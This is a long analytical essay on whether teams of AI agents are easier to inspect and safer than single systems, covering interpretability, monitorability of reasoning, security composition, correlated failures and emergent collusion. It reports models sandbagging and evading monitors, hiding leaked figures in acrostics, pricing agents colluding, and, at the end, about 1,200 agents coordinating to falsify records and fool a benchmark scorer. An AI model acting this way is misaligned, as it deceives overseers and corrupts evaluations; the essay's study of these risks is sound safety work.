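When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read suspicious search results, the words on the list showed that it had recognised an attempt to slip it instructions. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests, the list included "fake" and "fictional", and removing those concepts from the model's internal state could make it behave badly in ways it otherwise had not.

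But a list of words doesn't fully explain what a model is doing. The lens might produce "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the three are related. It has trouble with concepts that have no single-word name, and some of its lists make no sense. It also reads only part of what happens inside a model. Anthropic reports that Claude still chatted normally when researchers stopped it from using that part, although it lost its more complex reasoning. A bad habit that training had made automatic might therefore not appear in the lists. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens as one tool among several and don't claim that it is enough on its own to monitor a model.

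The lens also requires access to the model's parameters. A laboratory that runs a swarm of its own models has this access, and needs to calculate J only once for all the copies of a model. In an open market, a firm usually can't access the parameters of a competitor's agent, even if its own agent does business with that agent every day. Whether the lens can be used therefore depends more on whether the agents have one owner than on whether they form one system.

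### When a model writes less down

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives inspectors something much easier to read, but this record may be getting less useful. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026), GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's written reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model has more control over what it writes there.

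OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of how easily one model can monitor another. The first model does a task, and the second, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did, such as whether it cheated on a coding problem. The monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or both, and its score falls if it misses something or raises a false alarm. Astra was harder to monitor than Sol at most lengths of reasoning when the monitor saw only the reasoning. It was also generally harder to monitor when the monitor saw both, but easier when the monitor saw only the actions and outputs.

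Most of the decline came from Astra writing less, and sometimes almost nothing. When the two models wrote equally long reasoning, the gap largely closed on several tests, but not on one set of health questions. On those questions, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning looked independent of that opinion.

Astra could also evade monitors when OpenAI told it to, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test without being caught. OpenAI found no sign that it could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The company considers Astra better behaved than Sol, partly because it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. That may be true, but Astra's ability to evade monitors makes it harder to confirm.

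Future models could be even harder to monitor. Astra uses a looped Transformer, a design that runs text through some of the same layers repeatedly before the model writes its next word. OpenAI is quite confident that this design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were more worried that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to help create an industry standard for readable reasoning.

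These results give some support to using many weaker agents. Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing anything down. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that it may be able to complete tasks about ten times as long this way. A team of weaker models would have to write down more of its work, so it might be easier to monitor than a single model as capable as the whole team. But this advantage disappears if developers build their teams from their strongest models, as they often do.

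### Reading what passes between agents

A team of agents also leaves records that a single system doesn't. They are easier to understand than anything inside a model, and Drexler's functional transparency relies on records like these.

| | Inside one model | Between agents |
|---|---|---|
| **What an inspector can read** | Words linked to the model's internal state | Messages, requests to use tools, and permissions |
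| **Who can read it** | Anyone with the model's parameters | Anyone who runs the channel or keeps the logs |
| **What it can reveal** | Signs of an intention before the model acts on it | Unusual requests before anyone grants them |
| **What it can miss** | How concepts fit together, and automatic behaviour | Private reasoning, and information hidden in ordinary text |

An inspector who reads only the messages between agents is in much the same position as OpenAI's action-only monitor, which did substantially worse than the monitors that could also see reasoning. Actions alone can reveal many kinds of serious harm, such as a highly destructive command. They are much less helpful when an agent does poor work on purpose, because deliberate failure can look like an honest mistake. If one agent asks another to check a design and gets back "no problems found", the message doesn't show how carefully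 the second agent checked.

Messages can also contain hidden information. In one of OpenAI's tests, both models leaked the same confidential financial figures in a recap of a conference. Astra usually put them in encoded comments that were easy to spot, while Sol used subtler methods, such as acrostics and picture captions. Astra scored better with the action-only monitor on this task simply because it was worse at hiding the leak. A person reading Sol's recap might have noticed nothing wrong.

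A distributed system gives inspectors more to read. But to see how each agent reached its decisions, they still need the agents' written reasoning or a way to look inside the models, as they would with a single system.

### How two safe agents can leak a secret

Even a perfect inspection of every agent might not show that the whole system is safe. Suppose a clinic uses one agent to manage patients' records and another to send email. The records agent can read private files and answer questions from other software in the clinic, but it can't send anything outside. The mail agent can write to patients, but it can't open the files. An inspector who checks them separately would probably pass both, since neither can leak private information on its own.

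The clinic then lets the mail agent ask the records agent about appointments. One appointment is unusually long, so the mail agent asks why, to write a more helpful reminder. The records agent answers that it is the patient's first chemotherapy session. The patient hasn't told her family about the treatment, but the mail agent mentions it in the reminder and sends it to an address she shares with them.

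Neither agent exceeded its permissions or had a harmful goal. A very thorough inspector might have tested how the mail agent handles private information, but its permissions gave no reason to expect that it would ever have any. The clinic wanted a guarantee about the whole route from the files to the outside world, but the permission for each part looked harmless by itself.

The clinic could prevent this particular leak by mapping which agents can talk to each other. Thirty agents have at most 870 one-way connections (30 × 29), far fewer than the number of teams they could form. An inspector can look for every path from the private files to the outside and put a filter on each one. The filter could let the records agent send only the date and time of an appointment.

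This filter is a small version of the monitored gateway that Tomašev and colleagues propose. A single agent would have no obvious place for one. But the filter stops only the leaks its designers thought of. If the records agent tried to reveal a diagnosis, it could schedule serious cases at five past the hour and everyone else on the hour, and every message would still contain only a date and a time.

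### McCullough's result

Computer scientists were already working on this kind of problem in the 1980s, when they wanted to build systems for users with different security clearances, in which people with low clearance could learn nothing about secret activity. One guarantee they developed is noninterference, which roughly means that secret inputs don't affect what low-clearance users see. For systems that behave partly at random, a looser version requires only that whatever those users see could have happened with any secret input.

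McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that two systems can each meet a condition of this kind, yet fail to meet it when connected. In a simplified example, systems A and B exchange secret messages, and each adds a random number of meaningless ones. When the day ends, each publishes only whether it sent and received an odd or even number of secret messages in total. A also receives secret orders from outside, and an observer wants to know whether one arrived.

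| | Orders to A | Messages from A to B | Messages from B to A | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No order** | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 (odd) | 7 (odd) |
| **One order** | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 (even) | 7 (odd) |

An observer can't tell from A's announcement alone whether an order arrived, because an even total could also mean that A sent one more meaningless message. The same is true of B's. But A and B count the same messages to each other, so only an order from outside can make their totals differ. An observer who hears "even" from one and "odd" from the other therefore knows that an order arrived. The pair breaks the guarantee even though each system meets it when tested alone.

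The leak depends on messages going both ways. If B sent its meaningless messages to someone else, A wouldn't count them, and their random number would hide the order. McCullough conjectured that noninterference holds whenever the connections contain no feedback, and Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved it. They also found a way to preserve noninterference when connecting systems with feedback. Agent teams have a lot of feedback, because lead agents and subagents respond to each other, and so do agents that share a message board.

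Some security guarantees do survive when systems are connected. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes a condition called restrictiveness, which holds for a group of connected systems if it holds for each of them. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) compares several conditions and finds that a strict one, separability, also survives when connected systems feed back into each other. Separability roughly requires that any permitted secret activity be possible alongside any permitted public activity. System A would fail this test by itself, because its public announcement always depends on its secret messages, so an inspector who tested for separability would have caught the problem before anyone connected A to B.

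So checking parts can work if inspectors test for a property that still holds when the parts are connected. Mathematicians can prove this for some definitions of secrecy because those definitions are exact. "Harmless" has no comparable definition for a language-model agent, and it is hard to see how anyone would write one that covered every situation.

McLean's analysis also shows that a log alone can't prove that these guarantees hold, because they depend on what else the system could have done and a log records only what it did. For example, a log of the clinic's email might show an appointment at 10:05. To find out whether the time revealed a diagnosis, an inspector would have to know which time the agent would have chosen for a healthier patient.

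This shows that inspectors can't assume safe agents will stay safe when people connect them, though it doesn't show that they usually become dangerous. Later work on AI reaches similar conclusions. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt warned in 2024 that people could combine individually safe models to do harm. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that safe agents don't guarantee a safe group even when one organisation controls all of them.

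One failure Reid and colleagues describe occurs when an agent is wrong about what another agent knows. For example, a personnel agent might ask an IT agent to set up a new employee's accounts, assuming it knows that she starts next month. The IT agent sets them up immediately, and they sit unused and unmonitored for weeks. Both agents did competent work, so testing their skills separately would not have revealed the problem. Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole team, first in simulations and then in stages that gradually expose it to more real consequences. This is sensible, but it gives up much of the convenience that made separate parts attractive.

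### Will the boundaries stay readable?

An inspector needs to understand both what each part does and what passes between the parts. Ngo argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that systems built to allow this would lose to their competitors. He objected to requiring that people design or even understand the modules, not to modules themselves, because engineers get better results when training is free to find its own structure. For example, while writing the essay he had to keep a general impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how to divide that work between separate services.

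Ngo presents this as a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe one at a time, while weak services are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a single agent.

Drexler answered that people had drawn too broad a lesson from end-to-end training, in which developers train a whole system on its final results. Such training works well on narrow tasks, but general ability involves many tasks with different results, so there is no single result to train on. He also expected few direct links between skills as different as organic chemistry, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek. If an agent did combine such skills internally, he thought separate services could use the same methods, such as exchanging vectors instead of words or training together on jobs they often share.

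Under this last suggestion, services that exchange vectors and train together might well match a single agent, but people could no longer read what passes between them. So Drexler could be right that services can compete with a single agent, even if Ngo is right that they can't do so while their communication stays readable.

Developments since 2019 have supported Ngo's view of what happens inside models and Drexler's view of what happens between them. Developers built general language models by training one large system on a huge amount of text and letting it learn its own internal structure, rather than by assembling parts that people had designed to be readable. But agents mostly write to each other in ordinary language, and teams that do so have outperformed single agents on some tasks, so a readable boundary around a whole model has not yet been an obvious handicap. Learned structure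 can sometimes be read too, since Gurnee and colleagues found that many parts of a model seem to use a common internal format that people can partly translate into words.

Training agents together, as OpenAI now does with some of its models, could change this. The training rewards a team for its results, so clear writing helps only as far as the other agents need it. Models that learned from human text strongly tend to use ordinary language, and an agent that works with unfamiliar partners has good reason to keep using it. But two agents that always work together might gradually adopt a shorthand that no one else can follow.

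Astra shows that readability can decline without anyone intending it. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of Astra's reasoning, but Astra's control over that reasoning still grew during training. Messages between agents may stay readable for longer because another agent has to understand them, but a person still might not be able to.

Developers could check for a private shorthand by having an outside model reword every message before delivery while keeping its plain meaning. If the team then did much worse, the original messages probably contained information that an ordinary reader would miss. Developers could also reward agents for writing messages that an outsider understands, and measure how much this reduces performance. Ngo's objection is much weaker if the reduction is small, but if it is large, companies will be tempted to let their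 agents write in whatever way works best.

### Measuring what inspection can catch

Researchers could adapt OpenAI's comparison of monitors to test whether a distributed system is easier to inspect. They would match a team of agents and a single system for ability and speed, then secretly instruct each to misbehave on some tasks. One monitor would see only messages and actions, a second would also see written reasoning, and a third would see all of that plus readings from inside the models. All three should have the same false-alarm rate, so that none can do well just by flagging everything.

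If monitors had the same kinds of access to the team and the single system but caught more misbehaviour in the team, dividing the work would make inspection easier. If they caught more in the team only when they couldn't see any reasoning, the team's messages would mainly replace information that a single system could provide in another way. The researchers should also repeat the test after training the team together, because its messages are most likely to become harder to read then.

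A separate experiment could test whether safe parts make a safe whole. Researchers would check a large pool of agents one by one, form teams at random from those that passed, and measure what share of the teams caused harm. They would compare this share with the failure rate of equally capable single systems that had passed equally demanding tests. Some teams should have only one-way connections between agents and others should have feedback, because the security theorems suggest feedback could make a large difference.

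Inspectors could rely on checking each agent separately if teams of approved agents rarely failed, and it would be much easier to govern a market that agents join and leave every day. If such teams failed much more often than single systems, inspectors would have to test each team as a whole, and again whenever an agent joined or a connection changed.

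## Do many agents fail separately or together?

Suppose each of a thousand agents has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in the next year. The chance of a disaster still depends on how many of them have to fail to cause one, and on whether they tend to fail at the same time.

### How many failures a disaster needs

Suppose each of n agents has a chance p of failing, and assume for now that the failures are independent. The chance of disaster depends on how many agents must fail to cause it, which varies between catastrophes. If one failure is enough, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is 63% for a thousand agents that each have a 0.1% chance of failing. If every agent has to fail, the chance is p^n, which is one in a billion for three such agents.

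| Disaster | How many agents have to fail | What more independent agents do |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gives a terrorist a working recipe for a pathogen | One | Raise the risk |
| A dangerous drug design gets past a series of checkers | All the checkers | Lower the risk |
| A power grid run by agents loses too much supply and collapses | Some minimum number | Usually lower the risk, if each agent runs a smaller part |

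The pathogen case is worse than the formula suggests, because a terrorist can try one agent after another until one helps. Having many agents helps most in the grid case. Suppose 100 agents each run part of the grid and have a 1% chance of failing on any given day, and the grid collapses only if ten or more fail on the same day. If they fail independently, the grid collapses about once in 36,000 years. A single system with the same 1% chance of failing would black out the whole grid three or four times a year.

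A single system as capable as a thousand agents would do as much work as they do, so it may be no safer, even when one failure is enough to cause disaster. If each job carries a 0.1% risk of failure, a thousand jobs carry a 63% risk of at least one failure, whether they are done by one system or a thousand agents. Dividing the work adds danger only if the risk comes with each agent rather than each job, for example because each agent's training could go wrong in its own way.

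### Yudkowsky's messengers

Yudkowsky replied to Waser that engineers could put the backup parts inside one AI. To support this, he imagined a society that sends urgent messages by runner. A runner collapses if any organ fails, so the message arrives with probability (1 − P1)(1 − P2)(1 − P3) and so on, where each P is one organ's chance of failing. The society therefore learns never to rely on one runner.

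Now suppose two runners can merge into one with two of every organ. The merged runner collapses only if both copies of an organ fail, so the probability of success becomes (1 − P1²)(1 − P2²)(1 − P3²) and so on. The table gives the chance that the message arrives for simple and complicated runners.

| | 3 organs, each failing 10% of the time | 100 organs, each failing 3% of the time |
|---|---|---|
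| **One runner** | 0.729 | 0.048 |
| **Two separate runners** | 0.927 | 0.093 |
| **Twelve separate runners** | 0.9999998 | 0.443 |
| **Two runners merged into one** | 0.970 | 0.914 |

With three organs, a dozen separate runners are more reliable than the merged runner, and even three separate runners do better than the merged one, at 0.980. Yudkowsky claimed that the merged runner is probably much more reliable than a dozen separate ones and "cannot possibly be worse", because anything that destroys it would also destroy two single runners. That is true of two runners, but the other ten might still get through.

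With 100 organs, Yudkowsky is right by a wide margin, and matching the merged runner would take 51 separate ones. A runner with that many organs almost always has something wrong with it, so each additional runner helps only a little. The merged runner can keep going with several failed organs, as long as no two of them are a pair. Since AI systems have many parts, the second column may be closer to what he had in mind.

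Reliability engineers know the general rule as the Barlow–Proschan principle. Suppose two complete sets of parts are combined into one system, in which each part works if either copy of it does. The combined system then works whenever either set would have worked alone. The rule holds for any system in which repairing a part never makes things worse. *Barlow and Proschan principle for coherent systems* (You and Li, 2025) proves a version for parts whose lifetimes depend on one another. But the principle compares equal numbers of parts. Two separate runners have six organs in total, as does one merged runner, while a dozen separate runners have 36, so the principle doesn't support the claim about a dozen.

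The principle also assumes that the parts connect perfectly. If the merger failed more than about 4.5% of the time, two separate three-organ runners would be the better choice. The merged runner also has to take one road, while separate runners can take different ones. If they do, and every road has a 10% chance of an ambush, two separate runners succeed with probability 0.882 and the merged runner with probability 0.873. An AI system's "road" might be its data centre, its owner or the password that controls it, and spare parts inside the system don't protect any of these.

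The calculation has a bigger problem when the organs are software, because two copies of a program will usually make the same mistake on the same input, while two hearts can fail for unrelated reasons. The chance that both copies fail is therefore closer to P than to P².

### When a tenth of failures have a shared cause

Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, because a reactor's safety depends on backup pumps and generators that might all fail at once. The simplest method in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's risk-assessment handbook is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of a component's failures come from a common cause that disables every component in the group, and that the remaining 1 − β affect only that component.

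Take two backup units that each fail with probability 0.01. If they are independent, both fail with probability 0.0001. If a tenth of failures are shared, both fail with probability

βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108

which is almost eleven times as high. Adding a third unit only lowers this to about 0.00100, and no number of further units can bring it below 0.001. The same change ruins the good result for the power grid. If a tenth of the agents' failures disable all 100 at once, the grid collapses about once in three years instead of once in 36,000.

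But when one failure is enough for disaster, shared causes make disaster less likely. If the thousand agents described at the start share a tenth of their failures, the chance of at least one failure falls slightly, from 63% to 59%. If they share all their failures, the chance falls to 0.1%, but then all thousand fail together. Agents with a shared origin may therefore go long periods without an accident, which could lead people to overestimate their safety.

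The model is crude, since a flaw can also disable only some of the agents, such as three out of ten. The NRC's models give a separate probability to each number of simultaneous failures. The NRC lists shared conditions of use, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance as things that can link failures. It notes that buying from a different manufacturer doesn't guarantee a different design. Similarly, AI products with different names can run the same model.

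Even designs that really are different can share a weak part. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, the packing that seals the backup pumps failed in both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven kind. Engineers use two kinds so that losing one source of power won't stop both, but this failure didn't involve the power source. Two AI models from rival companies might likewise run on the same cloud service or use the same faulty software library.

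### Twenty-seven programs that should have differed

The value of β for AI agents is unknown, and the tenth used above is only an illustration. The best-known experiment used human-written programs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested a method in which programmers work separately from the same specification, all their programs run side by side, and the majority answer wins. The method is much more reliable than a single program if the programmers make separate mistakes.

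Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran every program on the same million test cases and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

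The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed on the same test 1,255 times. If they had failed independently, this would have happened about 126 times. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some programs failed together because their programmers had made the same mistakes. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact mathematics but can fail when a computer rounds numbers. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student tested for only one of the two possible angles, 0 and 180 degrees. About half of the 45 faults appeared in two or more programs, including programs from different universities. One of the most experienced programmers made several of the same mistakes as the others.

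Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that debugging removes unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If the second explanation applies to AI agents, more testing would make each agent more reliable, but a growing proportion of the remaining failures would be shared.

They said that the result might not extend to other programs and that the method could still be useful. Their data supports the second point, because no more than eight programs ever failed on the same test, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right on every one of the million tests. Voting was still less reliable than it would have been if the programs had failed independently, and a vote among three of them would have given far less protection.

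Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the programmers' development environment would do little to reduce shared faults. It is also hard to prove that a group is free of them. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. To be 95% confident that three checkers together miss fewer than one dangerous design in a billion, an inspector would need about three billion tests without a miss.

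Some engineers use a second program to detect errors rather than to vote on the right answer. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the flaps, and the system disconnects if they disagree for long enough, because the crew can land without it. A Swedish railway used the same idea, turning its signals red when its programs disagreed. Two AI agents could stop and wait for a person whenever they disagreed. This works only where stopping is safe, and it misses any mistake that both agents make.

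### Different models, same wrong answers

Language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again. But language models learn from much of the same text, whereas the students at least had different educations.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will agree on most of the right answers anyway. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another set, which mostly had nine wrong options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13%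 at random.

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim, Garg and colleagues accounted for company and design. This suggests that the best models from several companies may provide less variety than weaker ones.

Random guessing is a low standard, though, because some wrong answers are so tempting that people who had never met would also choose them more often than chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) makes a rough comparison with people. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3.

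Correlated errors reduce the benefit of averaging forecasts. By a standard formula, averaging the forecasts of n equally accurate forecasters whose errors have a correlation of r is worth as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1 independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2, and a million such models would be worth only about 1.3.

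Majority voting did worse than the best single model in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These shared errors may explain only part of the vote's shortfall, since weak models may also have outvoted strong ones.

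Shared errors are a particular problem when one model checks another. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. The effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own company. The AI critics that Drexler proposes would have the same weakness if they came from a few closely related families of models.

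In a hiring simulation from the same research, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About a fifth of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had picked at random. Some of this difference is reasonable, since accurate models should reject the same unsuitable people, but if one model misjudges an applicant, the others may also misjudge them.

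None of these experiments measured dangerous behaviour. Two models could share a mistaken belief about contract law without sharing a weakness that lets an attacker take them over. The results matter most for plans that rely on several models to catch an error, and they make it hard to justify multiplying the models' error rates as if their errors were independent.

### When one failure causes the next

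Agents with nothing in common can still fail together if one agent's failure causes another's. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to have such cascades, because their parts interact in ways operators can't foresee and are so tightly coupled that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow doubted that extra safety devices would solve this, because each device adds new interactions.

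A team of agents that shares a message board and works faster than people can read fits this description well, unlike a team in which a person approves every step. Perrow's argument is therefore more about how closely agents depend on each other than how many there are. A single system can have the same problem, and his leading example was the accident at one nuclear plant, Three Mile Island.

Buldyrev and colleagues (2010) modeled how dependence between two networks, such as a power grid and the computer network that controls it, can turn a moderate loss into a collapse. Each power station is paired with a computer, and each works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main part of its own network. When some stations fail, their computers stop. This cuts off other computers, whose stations then stop too, and the damage can pass back and forth many times.

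In the simplest version, the links are random and each node has four on average. A single such network keeps a large connected part until about 75% of its nodes have failed. Two such networks that depend on each other collapse completely after a random loss of about 39% of the nodes in one of them. The collapse is also sudden, so a small additional loss can destroy a system that seemed to be working. Real networks aren't random and often have local backups, but the result is a good reason not to let AI agents run both a service and everything needed to repair it.

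Redundancy can even start a cascade. In October 2025, Amazon's cloud business had an outage that disrupted websites and apps around the world. According to Amazon, other software used an address record to find DynamoDB, a large database service. Three independent copies of a program kept the record up to date, so that updates would continue if one copy failed. One copy ran unusually slowly and replaced a new version of the record with an old one. A second copy then deleted the old version in a routine clean-up, which left the address blank.

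Amazon's engineers restored the address within about three hours. By then, another system that relied on the database had lost track of many of the servers Amazon rents out. It had to check so many at once that the checks timed out and went back into the queue, and customers had trouble starting new servers until the next afternoon. The copies were meant to protect against the failure of any one of them, but they could also interfere with each other.

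Language-model agents can spread false statements as well as faults. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted an error in the instructions of the first agent in a team and counted how many other agents adopted it. In teams arranged as a chain, the error passed from one agent to the next. When several neighbours repeat the same mistake, an agent may treat each copy as separate evidence. In the researchers' model, an agent is more likely to adopt an error when more of its neighbours have. For example, if each neighbour has a 20% chance of passing the error on, an agent with five such neighbours has a 67% chance of adopting it.

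More capable models may not stop agents from failing together. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that large models reach almost total agreement and correct very few errors, while smaller models stay more independent. It suggests that other agents are more likely to defer to a capable model because its explanations are persuasive even when it is wrong.

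### How the layout of a team changes its errors

Other evidence suggests that agents can correct each other if the team has a good layout. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, layout and benchmark, keeping the tools, instructions and computing budget the same. In independent teams, agents worked alone and a program joined their answers without comparing them. Centralised teams had a lead agent that checked the work, decentralised teams debated, and hybrid teams had both a lead agent and direct messages between members.

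| Layout | Error amplification in the team's records | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single agent** | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| **Independent** | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| **Decentralised** | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| **Hybrid** | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| **Centralised** | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, from records of the agents' work, of how much extra computation independent teams' coordination failures caused. It doesn't mean that these teams failed 17 times as often, which would be impossible because single agents already failed on more than half the tasks. The last column, calculated from the average completion rates, shows a much smaller difference. Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that their amplification measure didn't significantly predict performance once they accounted for other features of the teams.

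*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a theoretical limit on a team's risk of failure relative to a single agent's. The limit applies if n agents do separate parts of a job, their errors are independent, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. The team is then at most n times as likely to fail as one agent doing one part. If a lead agent catches a share d of the errors, the limit falls to n(1 − d) times. With four workers, the lead agent would have to catch three-quarters of their errors to bring the limit down to the risk of one agent doing one part. This comparison is harsh on the team, because a single agent doing the whole job could make a mistake in any of the four parts.

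The independent teams did badly partly because nothing in them compared the agents' answers, so they ran extra agents without the benefit of a check. In teams whose members checked each other's work, factual errors fell by about 23% on average. But the checking took computation that the agents could have used for the task, and those teams completed about as many tasks as a single agent.

The effect of teamwork also depended heavily on the task. Centralised teams did 81% better than single agents on financial analysis, which divides naturally into parts. Independent teams did 70% worse than single agents on a planning task in which each step depended on the one before.

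Using different models is the obvious way to make agents fail separately, but it can hurt performance. In a small trial of 13 mixed teams on a web-browsing benchmark, those with a lead agent scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored two points higher, mostly because of their stronger member. A company that wants the best results today therefore has a reason to use only copies of its best model, even if a more varied team would be less likely to fail all at once.

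### When nothing breaks

All the calculations above start with a part that fails. Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with Knight, later argued that this leaves out an important kind of accident. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats reliability and safety as different properties, because a system can be unsafe even when every part works as specified.

One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. The spacecraft had leg sensors to detect the ground and software to shut down the engines on landing. Investigators concluded that the sensors had probably given a brief signal when the legs unfolded, as engineers knew they could, and that the software had treated this as a landing and turned off the engines while the spacecraft was still in the air. The sensors and the software both met their requirements, but the software's requirements didn't include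 ignoring that early signal.

Redundancy wouldn't have helped, because a spare set of the same sensors could have given the same signal, and a second copy of the software would have acted on it. Leveson starts from what the whole system must never do, such as turn off its engines while still above the ground, then works out which rules each part has to follow. A company that builds its own team of agents can do this before it switches them on. In an open market of agents, no one designs the whole system, so it isn't clear who would be responsible for working out the rules.

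## Harmful group behaviour that no one designed

NASA lost its lander even though every part had met its specification. A group of AI agents could cause harm in a similar way if each agent did roughly what its training rewarded but the group did something no one had planned. Such behaviour is emergent in the strict sense only if testing each agent alone would not have revealed it. There is now evidence of harmful group behaviour, but the most famous case only partly fits this definition.

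### Prices that rise without an agreement

The cleanest example comes from economics. Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put simple learning programs in charge of prices at competing firms in a simulated market. Each program kept a table with an entry, Q, for every price it could charge in every situation, where the situation was the set of prices from the round before. The entry estimated the long-run profit from that choice. After each round, the program updated the entry for the price it had just charged:

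new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (this round's profit + δ × the best Q in the new situation)

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The program usually charged the price with the highest Q and occasionally tried another at random. The programs couldn't exchange messages, and nothing in the rule refers to cooperation.

The programs learned to keep prices high anyway. On a scale where 0% is the profit from ordinary competition and 100% is what a monopolist would earn, two programs averaged about 85%. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually raised their prices again. A price war like this can make undercutting less profitable than keeping prices high. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a day at the high price and 6 a day in a price war. A seller that undercuts its rival might earn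 15 on the first day, but after five days of price war it would have earned 45 over the six days instead of 60.

A test of one program against a rival with a fixed price would have missed all this, because the program would have looked like a competent seller. Language models don't need the hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice that these programs did. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that agents running GPT-4 quickly reached high prices without any instruction to collude. Small, seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions substantially affected how high the prices went.

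It is less clear that having many agents made the market worse. A single system that set every firm's prices would have no rival to undercut it and could charge the full monopoly price. Collusion only brought the separate programs closer to that price. Adding sellers also lowered the average, to 64% with three programs and 56% with four. These results weaken the case for expecting competition between AIs to protect people, but they suggest that several agents may be little better than one, rather than worse.

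### A thousand agents on a message board

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was much larger and did damage outside a simulation. The fullest account of how the agents behaved is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records of about 1,300 agents, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

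To measure how well its models could break into software, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. Some of the tasks were probably impossible because the flaw didn't give access to the flag. According to OpenAI, no model has solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

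On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that it could leave messages in an internal service that other agents also used, and it asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. As far as METR could tell, they could have submitted it and received a perfect score. But they had read the benchmark's research paper and concluded from it that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. Much of their work over the next few days went into fooling this check, which OpenAI did not actually run. Although a thousand agents were in constant contact, they did not correct the mistake.

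One agent became the main organiser. It had the same task as the agent that had started the board but a much larger budget left, so the first agent sent it a file of notes. The organiser divided the work into three projects: replacing the programs under attack with easier ones, falsifying the agents' records, and interfering with the scoring. METR estimates that the organiser sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with the organiser.

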